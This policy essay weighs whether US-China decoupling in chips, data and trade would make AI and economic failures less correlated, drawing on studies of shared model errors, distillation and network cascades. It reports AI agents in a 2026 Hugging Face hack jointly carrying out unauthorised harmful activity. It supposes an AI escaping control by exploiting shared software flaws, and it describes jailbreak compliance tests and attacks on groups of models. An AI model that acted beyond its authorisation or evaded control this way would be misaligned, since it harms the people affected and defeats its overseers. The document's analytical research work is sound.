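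There are two good reasons to doubt that export controls explain so much of China's effort to build its own chip industry. First, the effort began before the controls, as China's 2014 chip fund shows. Second, Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Chinese leaders want to buy American chips while building an industry to replace them. If so, selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on them.

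Open exchange can evidently create a self-sufficient rival too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses solar panels and electric cars, two industries in which Chinese firms became formidable without any comparable controls. Tesla helped build a Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly work for rival Chinese firms.

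China still faces some chokepoints. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that weaknesses in chipmaking equipment still leave China with weaker chips and a need for foreign cloud computing. An analyst quoted by Electronics360 says that equipment controls have hindered Chinese progress in advanced chip manufacturing and packaging, while China has become strong in several other fields. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. The controls seem to have made the best chips harder for China to get and its own industry more determined to replace them. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) observe in *Semiconductors* that two people in the industry are likely to give opposite answers about whether the restrictions work. This may be because the controls can have both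 effects at once.

### Different clusters, similar machines

China's replacements differ most from American products in how whole systems fit together. In 2025 Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips to work on one task. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips, each about three times as fast as Huawei's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system was about two-thirds faster overall but used around four times as much electricity. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one cabinet and connects them mostly with copper, while Huawei had to spread its chips over 16 cabinets and join them with optical fibre.

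Huawei has since made this approach a doctrine. Sinolytics' *China's semiconductor landscape* describes the company's "Tau Scaling Law", under which it seeks gains from better coordination between circuits, chips and whole systems, not only from smaller transistors. Rising costs encourage the same approach elsewhere, so the controls are not the only reason for it. But a company that could buy the most efficient chips would have had less reason to design a system around so many weaker ones.

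Chinese chip firms are developing their own software but also making their chips work more like Nvidia's. Most AI developers are used to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei wrote an alternative called CANN, and Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes Chinese firms building software tools, networking equipment and AI models around domestic hardware. But Moore Threads, another Chinese chip designer, offers a tool that converts CUDA programs to run on its own chips. Huawei itself said in September 2025 that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would add a way of running many small tasks in parallel that programmers of Nvidia chips already use. The attraction is a large stock of programs that other people have already written, as it was for the Soviet bloc in the 1960s.

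The factories vary much less. The most advanced chipmaking uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine patterns. The Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, has never been allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older, mostly foreign deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print a fine pattern by splitting it across several exposures. This takes longer and leaves more room for error. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) projects that China's several hundred DUV machines will print millions of high-end chips in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI processors.

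Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were already using repeated exposure before EUV machines were ready. When the analysis firm TechInsights examined an early 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in 2022, it thought the manufacturing process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. China is now trying to reproduce the EUV machine as well. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a working prototype in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's technology. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

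American Affairs (2026) calls replacing foreign chipmaking equipment Beijing's top industrial priority. The quickest replacement is usually a machine that does the same job and fits into the same production line, so a government has good reason to copy. If China succeeds, it will be much more independent, but the world will have two makers of a similar machine.

So the controls have probably added some variety to the design of computing clusters and the software that runs them. A flaw in Nvidia's chips or software would be less likely to stop Chinese AI than it once was. For loss of control, differences between the AI models themselves matter more, because the same trained model behaves in much the same way on a Huawei chip as on an Nvidia one. If training has given a model dangerous aims, running it on different hardware will not remove them.

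## Whether American and Chinese AI systems fail in different ways

The hope that separate AI industries will make the world safer depends on American and Chinese models having different flaws. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes, because the companies may train them on much the same text with much the same methods.

In the extreme case, which computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture, everyone making a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. The usual example is hiring. If every employer screens applications with one program, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. Using different programs should help, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that ranked applicants with various language models and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' choices had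 been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% had none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates, so not all of the overlap was error.

### How to measure shared failure

Two good models will agree most of the time simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will still be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A measure called error consistency therefore looks at how much of the remaining 18% they also share:

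error consistency = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When the models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation r in the arithmetic for two programmes, so the diversity argument holds only if it is close to 0.

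Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence. Kim and colleagues simply counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer among the questions that both models got wrong.

These versions are useful for someone who wants one model to catch another's mistakes, because a different answer signals a possible mistake. They are less useful for assessing catastrophic risk. If an American and a Chinese system both escape human control, it matters little that they did so for different reasons, so the relevant measure is how often both fail.

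### What the studies found

Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard the two effects were closer, at 5 and 7 points. The company name on a model can also be a poor guide to its origin. One model from Google and another from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87%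 of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied behaviour rather than test answers. They had seven models trade in 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. More capable models were more alike in this leftover behaviour, and coming from the same company made no detectable difference. Two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company. The correlation between models was about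 0.5, so averaging over any number of them could not reduce the variance of the leftover behaviour below about half that of a single model. But only a few of the 21 pairs came from the same company, so the study could easily have missed an effect of shared origin.

In a further simulation, Ross and colleagues gave every AI trader commentary saying that the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Each of these markets contained copies of only one model, so the result shows how much damage a shared false belief can do, but not whether a mixture of models would have resisted it.

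Ross and colleagues tested only American models. Goel and colleagues included Chinese ones but, like Kim and colleagues, compared models by developer and level of ability, not by country. None of the three studies tests whether an American and a Chinese model are less alike than two American ones.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is one example from Goel and colleagues, who had a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family mark other models' answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a much larger Llama model made by Meta. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The two Qwen models evidently shared some mistakes that Llama did not make. But models from two American companies might have shown the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of nationality.

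Government testers have measured how often each country's models fail on safety, but not whether they fail together. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Even if the failures were independent, both countries' models would comply with 7.5% of the requests, hardly fewer than the American models alone. A second system's independence adds little protection unless that system is fairly reliable.

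### How much of the overlap comes from hard questions

Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

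Two unrelated models can fail on many of the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that one question in ten is hard, and that each model gets 1% of the easy questions and 91% of the hard ones wrong. Each model then fails 10% of the time overall, and both fail on the same question 8.3% of the time, so the correlation between their failures, r, is 0.81.

Mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect. If the key is wrong on a question, two excellent models may both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. This would make capable models' errors look more alike than they are.

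Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real monoculture, because researchers usually measure difficulty by how many models get a question wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement vanished, since any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The excess agreement returned as the researchers added models from other companies. On the larger leaderboard, the models also fell into two clusters. Accuracy and subject knowledge did not explain these clusters well, but who had built the models, and from what, explained them rather better. This hints that a model's origins matter, and national origin might be one of them.

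Shared failures can be counted with or without those explained by the difficulty of the problem, and both counts are useful here. If keeping a powerful AI under control is hard, American and Chinese developers may both fail at it, and the disaster will be no smaller for having that explanation. But decoupling can only remove the shared failures that come from what the developers have in common.

### Shared data and methods

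Developers in both countries train their models on public web pages, books and computer code, much of it the same. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The developers also read each other's papers and compete for high scores on the same tests. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the convergence in models' mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

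*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically why errors caused by shared data are hard to remove. Some of a model's errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers it starts with, and training again may remove them. Others arise because the data lacks a rare kind of case. Every model trained on that data has the same blind spot, and retraining on it doesn't help.

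Suppose a dataset is of such a size that a rare case has a 37% chance of not appearing in it, and that a model fails on the case if its data contained no example. If two countries each had a dataset of that size, the chances would be:

| Arrangement | Both countries' models fail | At least one country's models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same single dataset | 37% | 37% |
| Each uses its own independent dataset | 14% | 60% |
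| Both use the two datasets combined | 14% | 14% |

If the risk is best-shot, meaning that one country's success protects both, independent datasets are much better than a single shared one. Pooling those datasets is just as good in that case, and it is far better if the risk is weakest-link, meaning that one country's failure harms both. Separation looks attractive here only if both countries would otherwise rely on the same limited data.

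### Distillation between American and Chinese laboratories

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often do it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It can also help a company catch up with a competitor, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, forbid customers to use their models this way.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later said they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages they trained on would have included some AI-written text. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000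 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

These accusations come from competitors, and they don't show how much the Chinese models changed as a result. Still, the larger numbers are big enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its own R1 model into smaller ones in January 2025. Some of those smaller models were versions of Meta's Llama, so traits can also pass from Chinese models to American ones.

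The American companies have tried to stop the practice by closing accounts and watching for suspicious patterns of use. In April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with the companies and help them coordinate their defences.

Distillation seems to pass on weaknesses as well as skills. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, studied groups of open models that included both American and Chinese ones. They estimated how many different attacks it would take to make the models in a group answer harmful requests. If a few attacks are enough, the models share weaknesses. Training the models on outputs from the same teacher model reduced this number, by up to 31% in the most varied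 group, though the effect differed considerably between groups and teachers. In a group of small models, the number of attacks needed to break most of them fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5%, so their weaknesses had become more alike as well as more severe.

A student model can even pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a model made to favor owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favor owls too. The preference transferred only when the two models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, so a Chinese model distilled from Claude probably would not acquire hidden traits this way. An American product built on Qwen, however, starts with whatever flaws Qwen has.

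### When variety helps

The word monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. They point out that separate algorithms also make correlated errors, and that a single system can combine the judgements of many algorithms, which in principle lets it do at least as well as the algorithms would if used separately.

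They mainly discuss hiring, where the number of jobs is more or less fixed, so when one applicant is rejected, another can take the job. This is a good reason to think monoculture need not increase unemployment. But this part of their argument does not apply to a catastrophe, where the losses are not offset by gains to others.

Hedden and Raghavan take another argument for variety more seriously. If people repeatedly choose between two methods and always pick the one with the better results so far, unlucky early results may lead everyone to abandon the better method for good. In their simulation of 1,000 such choices, society was more likely to identify the better method when people were divided into groups that saw only their own results than when everyone saw all the results.

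Two communities of AI safety researchers who did not read each other's work would be in much the same position as the simulation's separate groups, and one might persist with a good idea that the other had dropped. But the simulation measured success by the combined results of all the groups, so somebody still had to pool the better evidence that separation produced.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) reports a similar problem. Models that train repeatedly on AI-written text tend to lose knowledge. To test whether variety slows this loss, Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then trained them on their collective output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first, but four models did best over the ten rounds as a whole. Two models started well and then deteriorated rapidly, which is not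 very encouraging for a world with two national AI industries, although each country has several developers.

After each round, Hodel and West shuffled all the models' outputs together and divided them up again. Their results therefore support having several different models that keep learning from one another, but are weak evidence about models that a government has cut off from each other. The models were also tiny, with fewer than 400 million parameters, while the largest Chinese models have trillions.

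### What cutting off chips, data and outputs would do

Different hardware does little to change how a model fails, and chip controls may even make models more alike. A developer short of computing power has more reason to distil someone else's model, which makes its own more like the original. The shortage may also encourage more efficient architectures, but shared training seems to affect how models fail more than architecture does.

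Data is hard to cut off, because developers in both countries already have copies of the public web. Private data could become more different as Chinese and American users talk to different chatbots. Chinese developers also have to follow censorship rules that American developers do not. These rules certainly produce different answers about Chinese politics, but there is no obvious reason they would produce different failures of control.

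Blocking distillation is the most promising way to make the failures of American and Chinese systems less correlated, because distillation can pass flaws directly from one model to another. Flaws could still spread through AI-written text on the web and through American firms building on Chinese open-weight models. A successful block would probably also make some Chinese models less capable. Less capable models tend to make less similar mistakes, but a lower correlation has little benefit if it comes from one side's models getting worse.

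This suggests that decoupling has so far done little to make the two countries' models fail independently. Researchers could check this fairly easily by testing American and Chinese models of similar ability and age on new questions that none of them could have seen in training. They would compare pairs from two American companies, pairs from two Chinese companies, and pairs with one model from each country. If the country where a model is developed affects how it fails, the mixed pairs should fail together less often than the others, after allowing for the difficulty of the questions. If decoupling is responsible, the gap should grow over time, especially after an effective block on distillation.

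*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a method that could help show whether American and Chinese models fail differently. It needs only a model's outputs, so it works for closed models as well as open ones. Tieman and Markou asked 38 models from 20 providers to answer open-ended prompts, then measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' answers together. Answers that follow similar patterns compress better. Pairs of models with less similar patterns chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated tests. When groups of five models voted, groups chosen for variety gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think this gain is modest partly because existing models vary so little.

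However, models that make different mistakes on chemistry exam questions might still behave the same way when given the chance to do something dangerous. Tieman and Markou mention the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together on harmful activity that nobody had authorised. Few of the agents refused. A more informative test than exam questions would put American and Chinese models in a simulation of that situation and count how often both took part.

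## How links between economies spread failures and absorb them

Even if American and Chinese systems had entirely different flaws, a failure in one country could spread to the other through the links between them. Cutting those links would prevent that, but it would also stop either country from drawing on the other's resources in an emergency.

Suppose each of two economies can absorb a loss of 10 units and collapses if it loses more. If they are separate, a shock of 15 to one of them destroys it and leaves the other unharmed. If they are linked and share losses equally, each loses 7.5 and both survive. But with a shock of 25, each would lose 12.5 and both would collapse, whereas only one would if they were separate. In this example, links help with shocks between 10 and 20 and do harm above 20. Most experience is of ordinary disruptions, so it could be misleading about how links would affect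 the very worst ones.

### A model of two linked networks

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this trade-off with a model in which grains of sand stand for load, such as the power that a substation has to carry. It works as follows:

1. A computer drops a grain on a randomly chosen point in a network.
2. If the point now holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link.
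3. The points that receive those grains may topple in turn. When the toppling stops, the computer drops another grain.

About 1% of the grains vanish as they move, so the sand does not pile up for ever.

A point with three links is equally likely to hold zero, one or two grains, so an arriving grain topples it one time in three. A toppling point sends out three grains, so it causes one further toppling on average. Cascades are therefore balanced between dying out and growing. Most end quickly, but a few spread through almost the whole network.

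In the main simulation, Brummitt and colleagues joined two networks of 2,000 points each. Each point had three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, where about 150 links joined the networks, the chance that a cascade toppled more than half of a given network fell by 70%. Above 0.075 the chance rose again.

The first links help because they divert load. At p = 0.075, each toppling causes on average about 0.98 further topplings in its own network and 0.02 in the other. A cascade therefore tends to fade in the network where it began, and the load that crosses to the other network usually causes only a small cascade there. But the two averages still add up to one, so the links move load without removing it.

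Too many links do harm because large cascades cross more easily from one network to the other, and can come back. Each new link also lets the two points it connects hold one more grain of sand, which increases the amount that can fall. The largest cascades across both networks combined kept growing as p rose, so the value that was best for each network individually, 0.075, was not best for the pair.

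Most of that growth came from the extra load. When Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing internal links to the other network instead of adding new ones, the largest joint cascades hardly grew. Replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones is roughly the reverse of that change, so if economies behaved like the model, it would do little to shrink the worst global cascades.

The 0.075 optimum is for two identical random networks whose owners each want to avoid large cascades at home and do not care about the other network, so it is not advice about trade. An owner who wanted to avoid small cascades, of up to about 50 topplings, would do best with no links to the other network. A government could therefore cut links, see fewer minor disruptions and wrongly conclude that it was safer from major ones. Unequal networks also have different optima. When one network had three internal links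 per point and the other four, the weaker did best at about p = 0.05 and the stronger at about 0.3. Two unequal countries might disagree about how far to decouple even if both understood the risks perfectly.

The model also assumes that load leaving one network no longer burdens it, which is roughly true of electricity. Texas has its own power grid, with few links to the rest of the United States, so it could import very little electricity when a freeze shut down many of its power stations in February 2021. Millions of homes lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. El Paso, a Texan city on the western US grid, kept most of its power, though it had also prepared its power stations better after an earlier freeze.

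Viruses are different because infecting a neighbour doesn't make a country any less infected. A link relieves the country only by bringing in doctors or vaccines.

### Better averages and worse extremes

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that interdependence makes enormous losses more likely. Many small failures largely average out when they are independent, but when they are linked, one can set off the rest.

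Suppose that each of 100 regions has a 10% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, and the chance that 30 or more fail is around one in 40 million. If they are linked so tightly that they always fail together, the average is still ten a year, but all 100 fail in about one year out of ten.

Taleb and colleagues go further and say that interdependence increases the probability of ruin, "ultimately to the point of certainty". This is too strong as a general rule, because in the sandpile model the first few links made a large cascade in either network much less likely. But the two papers agree that links make the largest failures of the whole system more likely, and those failures matter most for catastrophic risk.

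*Cascades of Failure and Extinction in Evolving Complex Systems* (Ormerod and Colbaugh, 2006) simulates both the benefits and the dangers of links. The model has 100 agents, which could be firms, countries or species, each with a fitness between 0 and 1. In every period a random shock hits some of them and eliminates those whose fitness is lower than the size of the shock. Agents can form alliances, which make both partners fitter but also pass part of any shock from one to the other.

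Alliances raised average fitness and made most extinction events smaller. With shocks of all sizes equally likely, the share of events that killed no more than a tenth of the agents rose from 25% to 73%. But near-global collapses, which killed more than nine-tenths, also took up a larger share:

| Size of shocks | Near-global collapses, no alliances | Near-global collapses, many alliances |
|---|---|---|
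| All sizes equally likely | 0.98% | 2.74% |
| Mostly medium | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| Mostly small | 0.01% | 0.18% |

The increase is less than threefold in the first row, where huge shocks are already common and links add only a little to the danger. It is roughly twentyfold in the other two rows because huge shocks are rare there, so a near-global collapse usually requires links to spread it.

These percentages are shares of extinction events, so if alliances also prevented some events, the table overstates how much more common collapses became. The comparison is also between no alliances and about 50 or more per agent, so it provides little evidence about moderate changes such as partial decoupling. In a version where all the agents started equally fit, the first few alliances made near-global collapses rarer and only further ones made them more common, as in the sandpile model.

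Links may also be most dangerous when trouble is already widespread. *How connected is too connected?* (Vié and Morales, 2019) models a producer with n partners that makes 2n goods if none of them fails and nothing if any of them does. A producer with no partners makes one. If each partner fails with probability p, expected output is 2n(1 − p)ⁿ. With ten partners, that is about 18 goods when p is 1%, far more than any producer could make alone. When p is 30%, it is about 0.6, less than the 0.7 expected from an isolated producer. The model exaggerates the danger because real firms can often replace a failed supplier, but that would be harder in a global disaster, when the other suppliers might be failing too.

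### Software that one country uses and software that both use

On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024), but many of the crashed computers belonged to organisations that many other people depended on. Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Stocks Soar After Global IT Outage* lists banks, airlines, retailers and telecoms companies among the victims. The outage also hit hospitals and broadcasters. Airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights and delayed almost 30,000, according to Euronews figures cited by China Daily (2024).

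The 2024 CrowdStrike outage largely spared China because hardly anyone there used the company's software. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that few Chinese organisations would buy from an American company that had spoken publicly about cyber threats from Beijing. Chinese airlines mainly used a passenger system from a domestic company, TravelSky. NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024) quotes an analyst who saw almost no effect on public life. The exceptions fit this explanation, as South China Morning Post's *Microsoft outage leaves China largely untouched as tech self-sufficiency campaign pays off* (2024) reported trouble at foreign businesses and luxury hotels.

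This is good evidence that separation can contain a failure. China Daily, a state newspaper, treated it as a reason for China to develop its own technology. But separation between countries doesn't stop a failure from spreading within one. If most Chinese airlines rely on TravelSky, a fault in its system could ground them all while airlines elsewhere kept flying. Using a wider variety of products within each country would help limit the spread of failures both between and within countries, and it doesn't require decoupling. An airline could run two security products on different computers, for example, though it would have to pay for both.

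The two countries also share much software that neither controls. One example is PHP, a free programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the world's websites. Chinese companies have used it heavily, and a Chinese developer, Xinchen Hui, was one of the main developers of the engine behind version 7. In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early and that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

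Sharing a programming language exposed both countries to the same flaws, but one repair would also work for both. If China had used its own language, Chinese engineers would have had to find and fix its flaws themselves, perhaps after attackers had found them. Export controls would have made little difference, because they generally exempt software that anyone can download.

If developers lost control of an AI system, it could also use a flaw in shared software, like those in PHP, to enter computers in both the United States and China. This could happen even if the two countries used separate chips and their AI models had no weaknesses in common. To prevent it, they would need separate operating systems, programming languages and websites, which is far more separation than current policies aim for.

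### What happens when countries produce more at home

During the covid-19 pandemic, many people blamed shortages on foreign suppliers and wanted production to return home. *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic* (Bonadio, Huo, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2021) uses a model of 64 countries' economies to test whether this would have helped. It estimates how much labour each industry lost, based on how strict its country's lockdown was and how much of its work people could do at home. It then traces how these losses spread through industries' purchases from one another.

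In Bonadio and colleagues' model of lockdowns, output fell by about 30% in the average country, and roughly a quarter of that fall came through foreign supply chains. The average fall was also about 30% when they ran the same lockdowns in a world without trade, because firms that could not buy foreign parts relied more on domestic ones, whose makers were under lockdown as well. Cutting trade protected a country only if its own lockdown was milder than those of its trading partners.

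The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reached a similar conclusion about shocks in general. It compared open trade with a scenario in which every country used tariffs, subsidies and restrictions on foreign sourcing to produce more at home. In the second scenario, world trade fell by more than 18% and world output by more than 5%, and individual countries lost between 1.1% and 12.2% of their output. When the OECD tested both scenarios with the same set of supply shocks, the localised economies were hardly more stable overall, and more than half were less stable.

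The OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions* found that, for most economies, domestic shocks matter more than foreign ones, though China is the second-largest source. Most shocks shrink considerably as they pass along supply chains, but a few cause effects more than three times as large as the original shock.

Neither model matches the split between the United States and China very closely. In the OECD's scenario every country turns inward, whereas these two countries are mostly trying to become independent of each other. In a milder scenario, trade between OECD members and other major economies, chiefly China, fell by 10%. Countries lost between zero and about 1.7% of their output, and North America was largely unaffected.

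The OECD also warns that its model groups products into broad sectors, which can hide a dependence on particular goods such as chips or critical minerals. The two countries' controls concentrate on these goods. A factory that cannot get a rare-earth magnet may have to stop even if the metals industry as a whole has plenty of suppliers. So the finding that localisation brings little stability is more convincing for trade in general than for the goods these controls target.

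Even at a chokepoint, a country can become less dependent on a supplier without ending trade with it. A new rare-earth refinery outside China gives the United States a second supplier, but banning Chinese rare earths would leave it with one again. Much of the safety attributed to decoupling comes from building spare capacity rather than from restricting trade.

### From ordinary shocks to catastrophes

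None of these cases came close to a global catastrophe. Nearly all the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed were working again within about ten days. In the supply-chain models, the factories survive and workers can return to them, and when part of the world is in trouble, the rest is usually in good enough shape to help. Links do the most good in that situation, so the models are weak evidence about a disaster that leaves few places undamaged.

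Trade's record of absorbing minor supply shocks well does not show that it would absorb a very large one, because long periods of calm can mislead. Taleb and colleagues point out that economic data since the 1980s looked so stable that economists called the period the great moderation. Meanwhile, banks were becoming more dependent on one another, and in 2008 they nearly collapsed together.

Taleb and colleagues think that any action with a real chance of causing ruin should be ruled out, because no finite benefit can make up for an infinite loss. But keeping the links between the two economies might let a failure spread everywhere, and cutting them might make war more likely. If both choices carry some chance of ruin, the rule forbids both, so deciding whether to decouple still requires comparing the probabilities.

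The evidence from ordinary shocks is more useful for understanding how failures spread, which depends heavily on whether a link moves a burden or copies it. Trade moves burdens. If a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption ruined harvests in some regions, people there might survive only if others could still send them food. Viruses and malicious software copy themselves, and cutting most of the links only delays them. If infections double every three days, stopping 90% of infected travellers delays an epidemic by about ten days, since it takes that long for cases to grow tenfold.

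Cutting nearly all travel links can delay the spread of a pandemic for much longer. New Zealand closed its border to most travellers in March 2020 and had vaccinated the great majority of its adults before COVID-19 spread widely there in 2022. It kept importing goods by sea throughout. The link to cut in a pandemic is therefore travel, which controls on chips and minerals don't restrict. Those controls also do little to stop malicious software, because it can spread through programs that both countries use.

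Disconnection might also help by leaving something intact from which to rebuild. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk kept the records it needed to run its network on about 150 servers that backed each other up, and the attack wiped almost all of them at once. According to Andy Greenberg in Wired (2018), one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server offline. Employees carried the data to England by hand, and Maersk used it to rebuild its network. A country that escaped a global failure might likewise help others recover, if it had what they needed and could still get it to them.

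## Whether one country can use the other's alternative when its own fails

A country can use the other's technology as a backup only if that technology still works and is compatible with what the country already uses. The technology's owner must also offer it or be unable to withhold it, and the country in trouble must accept it in time.

The arithmetic for best-shot risks, where one success is enough, assumed that a country could use any alternative that worked. Suppose instead that two independent programmes each fail 10% of the time, and that a working alternative has an 80% chance each of being compatible, being offered and being accepted. A country whose own programme fails can then use the other only 46% of the time, since the other may have failed too, and its chance of ending up with nothing rises from 1% to 5.4%. Together, these obstacles remove about half the benefit of the second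 programme, though none looks very serious by itself.

### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation comes close to meeting all these conditions. The four global systems are the American GPS, Russia's GLONASS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. The receiver needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. These satellites can belong to different systems. Combining two systems takes a fifth satellite because their clocks differ slightly, but it gives the receiver many more satellites to choose from.

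China built BeiDou largely because its army depended on a signal that the United States controlled. A staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2017) lists ending that dependence as one aim, along with creating a navigation industry and gaining prestige. In Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired Chinese officer traces the project to the Taiwan Strait missile crisis of 1996. Other officers warned that Washington could deny China access to GPS. Their fear was reasonable, because the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. China also tried to join Galileo in 2003 but later pulled out to concentrate on BeiDou (Taipei Times, 2020).

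China made BeiDou easy for foreigners to use. In 2012 it published a full technical description of a civilian BeiDou signal, so any chipmaker could build a receiver for it. Newer BeiDou satellites broadcast on a frequency that GPS and Galileo also use, and in 2017 American and Chinese officials signed a statement that their civilian signals were compatible. Many phones now use BeiDou, GPS, Galileo and Russia's GLONASS.

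The Galileo outage of July 2019, which lasted about a week, shows how well another system can substitute for one that fails. Receivers that relied on Galileo alone could not navigate, but those that also used other systems were unaffected, according to AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019). The European GNSS Service Centre said a malfunction on the ground had disrupted the calculation of time and orbits. De Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’* reports that an inquiry blamed mistakes during an upgrade.

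The GLONASS failure of April 2014 was shorter but more troublesome. Beutler, Dach and colleagues report that all the satellites began to broadcast false positions for themselves, wrong by up to 200 kilometres in each coordinate. Two satellites recovered after an hour, while others took up to ten. The signals carried no warning of the fault (van Diggelen, 2014), so some receivers that combined GLONASS with GPS mixed bad data with good. Positioning errors in Seoul reached 10 kilometres, and the failure severely affected 60 of the 180 receivers in an international monitoring network. At least one combined receiver handled the failure, according to Inside GNSS's *GLONASS Suffers Temporary Systemwide Outage; Multi-GNSS Receiver Overcomes Problem* (2014).

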